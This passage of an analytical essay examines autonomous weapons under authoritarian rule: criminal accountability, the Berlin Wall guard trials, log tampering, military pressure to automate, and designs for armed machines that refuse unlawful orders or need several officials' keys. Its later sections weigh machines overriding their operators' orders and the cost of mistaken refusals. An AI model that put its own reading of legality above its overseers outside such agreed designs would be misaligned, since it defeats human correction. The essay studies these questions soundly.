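This reply is morally convincing, but international criminal law only partly reflects it. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets this as excluding recklessness. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires only that the crime be wilful, which the International Committee of the Red Cross takes to include recklessness. SIPRI notes that an officer who knowingly took the risk of an indiscriminate attack might therefore be guilty under the protocol but not under the statute. Proof is also difficult, partly because automation bias may keep operators from noticing a risk.

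These rules cover war crimes, which occur only in armed conflict. When a government kills protesters in peacetime, ordinary homicide law applies, and in most countries it punishes at least some reckless killing. If someone is willing to prosecute, the accountability gap is therefore narrower for these killings than for killings in war.

Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, adds that soldiers who kill civilians by honest mistake already go unpunished. In his view, this accountability gap matters only if machines make it larger. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that we have to accept it. Bo also worries that courts will blame whoever is nearest. People kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When Bo wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted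 a war crime involving an autonomous weapon.

If no individual is guilty, the state can still pay compensation. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American soldier charged with murdering 17 Afghan civilians after he left his base without permission. The United States compensated the victims even though he had acted outside the chain of command. States disagree about whether they owe anything for a malfunction. Switzerland says they remain responsible, whereas the United States holds that an accident is not in itself a violation of the law of war. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) proposes a system of civil liability for cases in which nobody acted with intent or recklessness. Compensation may help victims of a foreign army, but it would hardly restrain a ruler at home, because his own courts would decide whether he owed anything and he would pay with public money.

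Making it a crime to fail to stop a machine would help restrain an authoritarian ruler. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks that heads for a bus full of civilians instead. It is uncertain whether a supervisor who just watches commits a war crime, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. This supervisor, known as a human on the loop, can now let an attack go ahead by doing nothing and hope that this is legal. If doing nothing were a crime, he would have reason to fear a later trial. However, the ruler could avoid the rule by deploying the weapons without supervisors.

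### Commanders who looked away

Generals rarely order a massacre in writing, so prosecutors often rely on command responsibility, the doctrine that a superior can be guilty of crimes he failed to prevent or punish. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out its three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, known about it or been at fault for not knowing, and failed to take reasonable measures against it.

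The standard of fault depends on the court and on the defendant's position. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be at fault if he should have known about the crimes, while a civilian superior must at least have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. A minister who arranges not to receive reports is therefore harder to convict than a general who does the same.

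If soldiers shoot 30 prisoners and their general hears rumours but asks no questions, he may be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility even though he ordered nothing. Now suppose that a machine he deployed shoots the prisoners. Some lawyers would treat the machine as his subordinate, but Spadaro disagrees, because the doctrine requires a crime by someone whom a court could punish. A machine has no intent, so it commits no crime and the general has not failed to prevent one. He might still be guilty of something else, for instance if he intended the deaths, but prosecutors would have to prove what was in his own mind, which command responsibility usually does not require.

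### Why the threat of a trial helps a soldier refuse

Soldiers who commit atrocities usually say they were following orders. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal rejected this as a defence in 1945, although judges could take it into account in sentencing. The Rome Statute is a little more lenient. It excuses a soldier who was legally bound to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. It treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. In 1958 an Israeli court, trying border policemen who had shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers returning home after a curfew had begun, said that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

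Many armies teach soldiers that they have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The duty is narrow and does not protect a soldier who refuses an order he merely thinks unwise. But an order to fire on unarmed people who threaten nobody is one of the clearest cases it covers.

In the earlier model of a soldier's choice, the law can make refusal more likely in two ways. The first is the threat of punishment for firing. If the punishment for refusing alone (P) is 10, guilt is 4 and a new government's penalty for firing (J) is 5, the soldier refuses if he thinks it more than 40 per cent likely that the others will. If the ruler could guarantee an amnesty, J would fall to zero and the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. The second is the duty to disobey, which gives a refuser an argument to make at his court martial. If that reduces P from 10 to 7, with J still at 5, the threshold falls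 from 40 to 25 per cent.

Fear of a trial can also encourage more killing. A soldier who has already killed protesters may face prison if the government falls, so he has a reason to keep shooting. In Croissant and colleagues' study of 40 uprisings, armies with a bad human rights record fired more often than the others. The threat of prosecution therefore works best on people who have not yet committed a crime they could be tried for.

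### The guards at the Berlin Wall

People who shoot for a government can be prosecuted after it is gone, as East German border guards were. About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. Guards had orders to prevent escapes, by shooting if necessary. After the two Germanies reunited in 1990, prosecutors charged many of the guards with homicide.

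In *The German Border Guard Cases*, Moens describes how most of the accused guards relied on East German law and their orders. The judges had to decide how far a young conscript could have been expected to see through what he had been taught. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on two guards who had shot a man on a ladder at the Wall. The court considered that their instructors may have presented every attempt to escape there as a serious crime, but it upheld the convictions because it thought that even an indoctrinated soldier could see that killing an unarmed fugitive was wrong.

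Another guard, K.-H. W., helped shoot a man swimming to West Berlin in 1972. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished him for something that was legal at the time. The court rejected his complaint in 2001, holding that East Germany's own constitution protected life and that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that flagrantly violated human rights. A partly dissenting opinion described him as to some extent a victim of the same system, since the border regime had threatened him too. The German courts had allowed for this in a way, since they gave most convicted guards suspended sentences.

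The leaders fared worse. *Victors' Justice* (2001) explains that judges convicted them as indirect principals, people who commit a crime through others. Egon Krenz, the last Communist leader, received six and a half years. Two senior defence officials served about two-thirds of their sentences, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany*. Eggleston (2001) reported that German commentators thought the ruling had important implications for other authoritarian regimes.

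East Germany had also placed mines along its border with West Germany, as well as automatic devices that sprayed metal fragments when someone disturbed a wire. These devices were crude precursors of autonomous weapons, since no guard pulled a trigger when one killed a refugee. Yet the leaders' convictions covered deaths from mines and automatic devices as well as from gunfire. Prosecutors could trace the written orders that went each year from the defence ministry to the head of the border troops and then to every unit.

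Machines therefore did not protect the people at the top from punishment. But a guard could aim to miss, and a tripwire could not.

The guards had little reason to expect a trial. In 1972 hardly anyone thought that East Germany would be gone within twenty years. West Germany tried to make the threat of prosecution credible by opening an office in Salzgitter in 1961 to collect evidence for future trials. East Germany's leaders repeatedly demanded that it close, which suggests they thought some guards might take notice, although they also objected to West Germany claiming any authority over their citizens. Chris Gueffroy was the last person guards shot dead at the Wall, in February 1989, and a court convicted one of the guards less than three years later.

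### Fewer defendants and fewer witnesses

Autonomous weapons remove the shooter who might fear standing trial for an unlawful killing. The people still involved, such as programmers and mechanics, have less to fear. SIPRI explains that developers may have finished their work long before the attack, in separate teams whose contributions are hard to trace. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors would also have to show that a developer helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. An engineer who only suspected what the ruler would do with the software would probably have little reason to fear prosecution.

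People who carry out unlawful killings are also witnesses to them, and some later confess. In 1995 Adolfo Scilingo, a former Argentine naval officer, publicly described throwing drugged prisoners out of aircraft into the sea. Other evidence of these flights already existed, but a participant's account was much harder to dismiss. Within weeks the head of the army publicly acknowledged that the armed forces had committed crimes.

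The more people take part in an unlawful killing, the more likely it is that at least one will give evidence. Suppose each participant has a 1 per cent chance of ever doing so, independently of the others. With 1,000 soldiers, it is almost certain that at least one will. With 20 operators the chance is about 18 per cent, and with five supervisors about 5 per cent. It is also easier for a ruler to watch five people for the rest of their lives, or have them killed, than to do the same to 1,000.

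Having fewer participants can make blame clearer, though. When a hundred soldiers fire into a crowd, each can say that his bullet hit nobody. Bo quotes a description of air strikes in which the analyst blames the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. If a president and one technician launched the machines, a court would have only two suspects, but it would be difficult to bring them to trial.

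### Logs that belong to the ruler

Machines could also provide better evidence than soldiers, who can forget, lie or protect their friends. An autonomous weapon could record who launched it, what target description it received, what its cameras saw and when it fired. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* reports widespread, though not unanimous, agreement among states that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. The weapon's record would help to show which human made the decision. SIPRI lists digital logs among the records that investigators find useful.

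Engineers can make a log hard to falsify by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry must recalculate every later code, and a court or another outsider that has kept a recent code can detect the change. In a country with independent courts, such logs might make it easier to punish an unlawful killing by a machine than one by a soldier. They could show what somebody told the machine to do, though not always why it did what it did, since even its developers may not know.

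The argument is much weaker where the ruler owns the logs. If the government holds the only copy, its engineers can recalculate all the codes or delete the file. They can also record false information from the start, so that a student appears in an intact log as an armed terrorist. Iran's police special forces commander said the police had used no firearms in January 2026. A log might have contradicted him, but the police would have controlled it.

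Outsiders can seldom demand such records. SIPRI notes that states mostly investigate themselves, need not share the details, and can refuse to help foreign investigators unless a binding UN Security Council decision obliges them to. Much of the evidence about Iran came from witnesses and amateur videos.

Meanwhile the ruler can use the log to catch operators who would otherwise have refused in secret, regardless of what the others did. Suppose the log also makes a later conviction so much more likely that J rises from 5 to 20. An operator who faces the full punishment for refusing still refuses only if he thinks it more than 20 per cent likely that the others will refuse too. In that case the log would make refusal less likely, even though it would make an atrocity easier to prove.

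Logs might still be useful after the ruler has fallen, as East Germany's written orders were. But officers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, spent weeks in 1989 shredding files and tearing them up by hand, and citizens occupied their offices before they could finish. A digital archive can be deleted in minutes. A copy abroad, or with a court the ruler does not control, would be safer, but it would have to be in place before he turned against that court.

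### When later punishment restrains people beforehand

States have a duty to prevent violations of the law of war as well as to punish them, as the ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023) points out. A trial held ten years after a massacre may matter a great deal to the victims' families, but it could have restrained the people involved only if they expected it at the time.

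In the model, the threat of punishment under the next government (J) makes a soldier more hesitant to fire only if he already thinks the current government might fall. If he is certain that everyone else will fire and that the ruler will survive, even a threat of life imprisonment has no effect on him, so the threat can't create doubt in a confident army.

Independent courts change this, because they may punish a soldier for firing even if the government survives. With the original values, and a penalty of 5 that he expects whatever the others do, he refuses if he thinks the others are more than 10 per cent likely to refuse, instead of 40 per cent. If the penalty is more than 6, he refuses whatever he thinks they will do. This may partly explain why officers in South Korea were so slow to obey in December 2024, and why some Latin American commanders who feared prosecution kept their troops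 away from the crowd.

Personal liability is most likely to deter soldiers from unlawful killing while the courts can still punish them, before a ruler has taken those courts over. It can also deter them near the end of a dictatorship, when they start to wonder who will govern next. In the long period between, it deters few, except perhaps officers who hope to travel or retire abroad.

A ruler who orders a massacre is equally liable whether soldiers or autonomous weapons carry it out. He may hesitate to order one if he expects to lose power and stand trial for it. Once he has ordered it, the prospect of a trial gives him a reason never to leave office, and autonomous weapons would make it easier for him to stay. His opponents might then have to offer him an amnesty to get him out, which would give the next ruler less reason to fear a trial.

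## Military effectiveness and the pressure to remove the human

Fear of a later trial is unlikely to keep armies from buying autonomous weapons, because armies want them for fighting other armies. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) noted that one soldier can do the work of several, machines can cover more ground for longer, fewer soldiers die, and the government can avoid conscription. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, adds that autonomous weapons can work where no radio signal reaches them. A government that buys them to defend the country will also have them available at home, so a strong military case for them gives more rulers access to them.

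### Jamming and the last kilometre

The typical weapon in Ukraine is a small drone with a camera and a bomb. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it by radio until it hits something. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributed 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones and called for an "Army of Robots".

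A jammer near the target can cut a drone's radio link just before impact, so some drones carry software that takes over for the final approach. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this software raises the success rate of attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian forces can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study relies heavily on interviews with officers and manufacturers, who have reason to be enthusiastic.

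The pilot still picks the target. The software locks on from about a kilometre away, or two in good conditions, and flies the drone the rest of the way. The drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and its pilot can still spare someone. So most of the improvement that CSIS describes doesn't require taking the decision away from a human.

A pilot can also avoid jamming by steering the drone over a fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. They cannot reach targets hundreds of kilometres away.

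Accounts of the weapons' autonomy differ partly because the weapons keep changing. CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in early 2025. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described limited AI functions in new models. By January 2026 both sides had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported in October that the use of AI-guided drones was growing and that jamming might be losing its effect.

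Russia may have gone further over Ukrainian cities. The American military analyst Rob Lee says it attacks Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv with AI-equipped drones whose target recognition makes many errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, December 2026). According to the Russian opposition journalist Michael Naki, jamming around Kyiv cuts the drones off from satellite navigation and their operators, and they then search for any target until their fuel runs out (24 Канал, *Украина достает российский тыл, а Кремль теряет контроль*). He says they have hit blocks of flats, a shopping centre and bus stops.

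If Naki is right, these drones are autonomous weapons, though very inaccurate ones. He thinks Russian commanders know how poorly the drones recognise targets and accept it because they want to terrorise civilians. But this is one commentator's account, and people on the ground can hardly tell a drone that misidentified its target from one that somebody aimed at a shopping centre.

Ukrainian specialists expect to need operators for some time. One of them explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. He would have an operator guide it to the right area and let it search there if the link fails. The drone would then select whom to attack within the area the operator had chosen.

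### The same strikes with fewer people

Better software reduces the number of pilots an army needs, even if a pilot still picks every target. Suppose a unit has to hit 100 targets and flies one drone at a time. It needs about 667 flights on average if 15 per cent succeed and about 133 if 75 per cent do, so one pilot can do the work of five.

Autonomous features also make drone pilots easier to replace. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with these features in half an hour to a day, whereas earlier training took extensive flight hours. This is very useful to a country short of soldiers, but it would also let a ruler quickly replace a reluctant pilot. In the selectorate model, a ruler can keep each supporter's loyalty with smaller rewards when more people are eligible to take that supporter's place.

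Ukraine offers much less evidence that one person can control many weapons. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit was using swarm software in combat, with three people doing work that would otherwise have taken about nine. That is a meaningful reduction in staff, but still far from one operator controlling 50 machines.

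Armies can also reduce the risk to soldiers without giving weapons any autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with no infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones, all of which people controlled remotely. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central aim, and the Lyptsi attack achieved this while people made every decision to fire.

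The biggest labour saving that CSIS mentions is in intelligence, where it says AI replaces 99 per cent of the human work in some analysis of sound and text. One Ukrainian system extracts information from group chats and intercepted messages. A secret police force could read citizens' chats in much the same way.

### Where twenty seconds matter

Defenders may have too little time to ask anyone for approval. Russia used about 1,500 jet-powered drones against Ukraine in July 2026, 2,850 in August and 3,200 in September, according to Atlantic Council figures in Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive*. These drones fly faster and higher than earlier models, and a mass attack can overload the defences. A missile that skims the sea leaves even less time. At 700 metres a second, it would reach a ship 40 seconds after radar first detected it 28 kilometres away. Navies have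 therefore carried guns such as the American Phalanx for decades. Once the crew has switched it on, the Phalanx can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

Few targets disappear that quickly. Suppose that a person takes 20 seconds to approve an attack, and that the chance to attack ends at a random moment, after T seconds on average. A delay of d seconds then loses a share of the attacks equal to

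1 − e^(−d/T).

The average times in this table are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Target | Average time before the chance is gone | Attacks lost to a 20-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile or drone | 30 seconds | 49 per cent |
| Rocket launcher that moves after firing | 10 minutes | 3 per cent |
| Crowd in a square | 6 hours | 0.1 per cent |
| Command post that moves once a week | 7 days | 0.003 per cent |

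Requiring human approval for each shot could cripple a missile defence. But weapons that only shoot down missiles are of little use for repression, so letting them fire without approval barely affects the argument that human control over lethal force is a check on authoritarian rule.

With planned strikes, the difficulty is the number of targets. If an army wants to hit 1,000 targets in a day and an analyst spends half an hour checking each, the checks take 500 hours, which requires 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A country that can afford 1,000 strikes a day can presumably afford 63 analysts. In Minab, where the school's entry in the database had been out of date for years, another half hour of checking would have added almost nothing to the Americans' workload and might have saved more than 150 people.

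Losing the communications link between an operator and a weapon is more serious than having a slow operator, because it can make the whole attack fail. This is the best military reason for letting machines choose targets far behind enemy lines, but it hardly applies to a government facing its own citizens. Protesters rarely have military jammers, and the police can put operators a few streets away. So an army would lose very little if a person had to be involved in every decision to use force against a crowd.

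### Whether a democracy would lose by keeping people in the decision

Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that countries have no choice but to let weapons fire without human approval. If a democracy waits for approval and its authoritarian enemy does not, they say, the enemy will shoot first and win, and the democracy may fall under foreign authoritarian rule because of a rule meant to prevent tyranny. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, describes this pressure as a need to go faster just to keep up. He also worries that it could lead to a "flash war", in which automated armies escalate a clash before people can step in, much as trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes.

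The competitive argument for removing people is strong for missile defence and for attacks beyond the range of any communications link. That does not mean a democracy must remove people from decisions where their involvement barely reduces military effectiveness. A country could match its enemy's automatic defences and still have someone check every planned strike.

Removing people can also make an army worse. Michael Horowitz co-wrote the study of West Point cadets and served in the Pentagon while it rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which armies first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and only later about the right amount. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and killed three allied airmen.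 In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. An enemy that automates while it is overconfident in the technology may lose more from such errors than it gains by acting seconds faster. Horowitz worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

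Horowitz also argues that, in periods of technological change, working out how to organise and fight with the new tools usually matters more to winning than having the best ones. The Union army in the American Civil War was slow to adopt repeating rifles because its generals did not trust them. The delay probably hurt its performance, but it still won the war. A democracy that was somewhat slow to automate might likewise fight less well without being defeated.

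A democracy may still find it hard to confine autonomous weapons to the front. In a 2018 article, Horowitz pointed out that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would look the same from the outside because they would differ only in their software. An army with autonomous software for fighting an invader could load it onto drones at home within hours.

### Armies that rulers weaken on purpose

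Many dictators have a further reason to want machines, because they keep their armies weak for fear of a coup. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) identifies four areas in which preparing for war conflicts with preventing a coup.

An army fights better if it promotes competent officers, but an officer who wins battles can also attract followers, so a ruler who fears a coup holds him back. Realistic training with large units teaches soldiers to fight together, and also gives plotters an excuse to move tanks near the capital. Field commanders who can make their own decisions react faster, but they might turn on the government before it notices. Sharing information lets officers coordinate attacks, and it also lets them organize a conspiracy.

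In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) expects rulers to make preventing coups their first priority even when a foreign enemy is dangerous. A ruler usually has time to correct his mistakes in a war on a distant border, but a coup can remove him in one night. The conflict between preventing coups and building a capable army is sharpest where one man or a group of officers rules without strong institutions. Single-party states such as North Vietnam face much less risk of a coup, so they can risk having capable armies. The book compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq, to show that such differences affect performance in battle.

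*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds that Iraq's army became quite effective late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein's view of the threats he faced had changed. An army may therefore fight badly because its ruler prefers it that way, and may improve when his priorities change.

Weapons that cannot mutiny might let him have both safety and strength. In one of the earlier examples from McMahon and Slantchev's model, a coup and the defence against an enemy each had a 0.8 chance of success, and the general rebelled because loyalty was worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34. Suppose the army now fights with machines that the ruler can switch off from his palace. This halves the chance that a coup succeeds but leaves the army just as strong against the enemy. The coup is then worth only

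0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.02,

and the general stays loyal. Before, the ruler would have had to weaken his army to get the same result. The danger is that an enemy who discovered the switch could use it too.

Machines would ease some of Talmadge's four conflicts more than others. A ruler can copy a skill onto 10,000 drones without holding an exercise near the capital. He can also let drones change their routes under fire and share what they detect, because they won't use that freedom to organize a coup. But officers who are afraid of him will still tell him what he wants to hear, so he will send the drones to the wrong place. He also still needs competent people to plan campaigns, even though he fears them.

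### Which rulers would trust the machines

A ruler who doesn't trust his own generals may not want to leave decisions to software either. Horowitz expects authoritarian governments to be sceptical at first, because they like to keep control of force at the centre, but he thinks their distrust of people may matter more in the long run. The pilots of a fighter squadron could attack the palace, whereas loyalists in a guarded command post could run a much larger robotic force. Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where a ruler might also fear that soldiers would refuse an order to launch. His argument is based on incentives, and he acknowledges that there is still very little evidence of how governments will behave.

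With remotely operated weapons, the loyalists in the command post can still make every decision themselves. A suspicious ruler might therefore prefer these weapons to autonomous ones, at least until he needed more of them than his loyalists could operate. He would get most of the protection from coups that Horowitz describes, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect him.

Central control also conflicts with the practice of setting rival forces to watch one another, because a ruler who puts all his drones on one network loses the protection that rivalry provided. Horowitz notes that Leninist governments such as China's rarely divide their forces in this way, so they may find it easier to centralise. According to Talmadge, these governments also have the least to fear from their armies. Personal and military dictators have the most to gain, but they promote people for loyalty and punish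 those who report bad news. This makes it hard for them to develop complicated weapons, so they would probably have to buy them and trust the seller.

This division may be too simple. China's Communist Party expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official reason was corruption, but a leadership that removes so many generals at once may feel less secure than the theory predicts.

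Democracies want the weapons as well. Horowitz argued in 2018 that nearly every type of government has a reason to develop military AI, since democracies want to spare their soldiers and autocracies want to depend less on people they distrust. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) likewise describes both as trying to replace human fighters. The war in Ukraine fits this pattern. Ukraine, a democracy outnumbered by its enemy, has made replacing soldiers its central military aim, while *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes an authoritarian government working towards similar machines. A dictator can therefore acquire the means to do without soldiers while giving the same reasons as democracies, perhaps sincerely.

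### Whether fewer coffins mean more wars

The deaths of soldiers also deter governments from going to war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer lives at risk, which makes going to war less politically damaging. Wars would then be easier to start, even if each killed fewer people. Gill, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, describes the appeal to politicians of a war that risks only "mangled metal and fried computers".

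Even if machines reduce the deaths in each war, total deaths could rise if wars become more frequent. Suppose ten wars in a decade kill 10,000 people each, or 100,000 altogether. If machines reduce the deaths in each war by 40 per cent, the total rises once there are 17 or more wars. A larger share of the dead would also be on the side without machines.

Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, doubts that each war would be less deadly. Salinas, an American army officer who fought in Afghanistan, points out that human attacks usually stall long before everyone is dead, because soldiers are frightened, exhausted or busy evacuating the wounded. Machines would keep attacking. A government could also fight for longer, because nobody would march to demand that it bring its machines home. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms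 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, build on the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues to call for arms control, but they do not measure how much more often governments would fight.

Research on older wars moderately supports the claim. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties increased tenfold. In a survey experiment reported in 2011, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that the prospect of conscription reduced Americans' support for war. In other survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support the use of force with drones than with ground troops. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval to continue bombing Libya, partly because the operation put hardly any American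 troops in danger.

Others think the public is less averse to casualties than this suggests. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied American opinion during the Iraq war and concluded that people tolerate casualties if they expect to win. On this view, a government that can promise success already has considerable freedom to fight, and replacing soldiers with machines adds less to that freedom.

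Countries may also retaliate less when they lose a machine rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in war games with military officers and other security professionals. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but escalated less when they lost a drone. Machines might therefore lead to more clashes and fewer full-scale wars, at least between countries that both have them.

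Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and dictators can tolerate far heavier losses. By mid-2025 Western governments estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded in Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin was still continuing the war. But he did care how he recruited them. When he called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, protests broke out in dozens of cities and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Afterwards his government relied heavily on large bonuses to attract volunteers, many of them from poor regions. With enough machines, he could have avoided both the call-up and most of the bonuses.

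## Refusal by machines and by the companies that supply them

If machines replaced the soldiers whom rulers now have to call up or pay, nobody at the scene of a protest could refuse to shoot. Engineers could still build the power to refuse into the weapon, lawmakers could divide it among several officials, or the company that supplies the software could keep some of it.

### A machine that declines unlawful orders

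Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve their superiors only within the law. An armed machine built on this principle would have much the same duty as a soldier, who must disobey manifestly unlawful orders.

A machine would have a major advantage over a soldier in refusing orders. It has no career or family for anyone to threaten, and its refusal would not depend on what others might do. If its software will not fire on a peaceful crowd, no machine with the same software will fire either, so the ruler would have no obedient 70 per cent to rely on.

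But the machine would first have to recognise that the order is unlawful. If a president told 200 armed robots to clear a square because terrorists had occupied it, the robots would have to work out several things.

- Are the people in the square armed, or attacking anyone?
- Is there a war in the square, or do the stricter rules for the police apply?
- Does the person giving the order have the authority to give it?
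- Is the robot's own task part of a larger crime?

The last of these is probably the hardest, because the president can divide the work. One group of robots blocks the exits, another drops tear gas, and a third has orders to shoot anyone who charges the barrier. No group receives an order that looks unlawful by itself. The president can also mislabel the targets, as when an operator sees only the words "armed terrorist".

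South Korea's soldiers did not have to answer such questions in December 2024, because acting slowly was enough. Engineers could design a machine to delay in a similar way, waiting whenever an order is doubtful and alerting a court or parliament, though this helps only where the court or parliament is independent.

Cruder rules would need less judgement. A drone could be programmed not to arm itself anywhere inside the country, or within a kilometre of parliament, unless somebody outside the government unlocks it. Checking a position on a map is much easier than assessing a legal argument, although the ruler's engineers might give the drone a false position.

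### Whose law the machine follows

A ruler who controls the legislature can make a massacre legal. A machine trained on East Germany's statutes and instructions would probably have shot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall, as some guards did. The courts that later convicted guards expected even an indoctrinated soldier to recognize that the shootings were wrong, but it is hard to expect the same of a machine whose instructors wrote all its training material about the border.

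Designers could program armed robots to rank the constitution and international human rights law above any decree. They would then have to decide whose interpretation prevails when a robot classifies an order as illegal and the president's lawyers say it is legal. If court rulings bind the robots, a ruler who has captured the courts also controls the robots. If nobody can overrule them, the robots act on their own interpretation of the constitution, which is also alarming, though less so if they can disobey only by doing nothing.

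The ruler can also change the machines. He may be able to replace the software of 100,000 robots in an afternoon, far less time than he would need to change the consciences of 100,000 soldiers.

Even under good laws, a machine that refuses only unlawful orders would kill people whom human soldiers sometimes spare. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives the example of George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it.

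This gap grows as the laws get worse. When a ruler writes the law himself, most of the orders worth refusing are lawful. An engineer could program a machine to spare some lawful targets at random, but this would restrain a ruler no more than scattered refusals by soldiers do, because he could send more machines.

### Refusals by mistake

A machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse wrongly. Suppose an army gives its machines 100,000 orders to fire in a year, ten of them unlawful. If the machines refuse nine of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, they will make about 1,000 mistaken refusals and nine justified ones. Some of these mistakes would lead to deaths, for example if an air defence gun refused to fire at an incoming missile because it mistook the missile for an airliner. Commanders would soon ask for a way to override the machines, and the ruler could then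 use it too.

The figures are very different for force used at home. If the same machines receive only 100 orders to fire on their own country's citizens, and ten are unlawful, they refuse nine correctly and about one by mistake, so roughly 91 per cent of the refusals are justified. A mistaken refusal also does less harm, since a crowd will usually still be there when human officers arrive to take over. An army could therefore let commanders override refusals at the front but not at home, provided that the machine can determine where it is and the ruler cannot change the boundary between the two.

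### Several keys for one army

Another approach is to have the machines carry out orders but make the orders harder to give. American nuclear missile crews work under a two-person rule, so no single officer can launch a missile. The president, however, can order a nuclear strike alone.

In the Forethought paper on AI-assisted coups, Tom Davidson and co-authors extend the idea to military AI. They want several independent officials to authorise any large deployment, so that no one person can direct enough machines to seize power. They also want military AI to be loyal to the law rather than to any person.

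Cryptography can enforce the first requirement without relying on the machines to understand it. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people. Suppose the machines start only when they receive a secret number, 7, and any three of five officials should be able to produce it. An engineer chooses a curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².

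The first official receives the value at x = 1, which is 12. The second receives 23, the third 40, and so on. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the first three officials can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two officials can't, because curves through their two points can have many different values at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, so two officials together learn nothing about the secret. Each deployment would need a new secret, because otherwise the president could reuse the old one.

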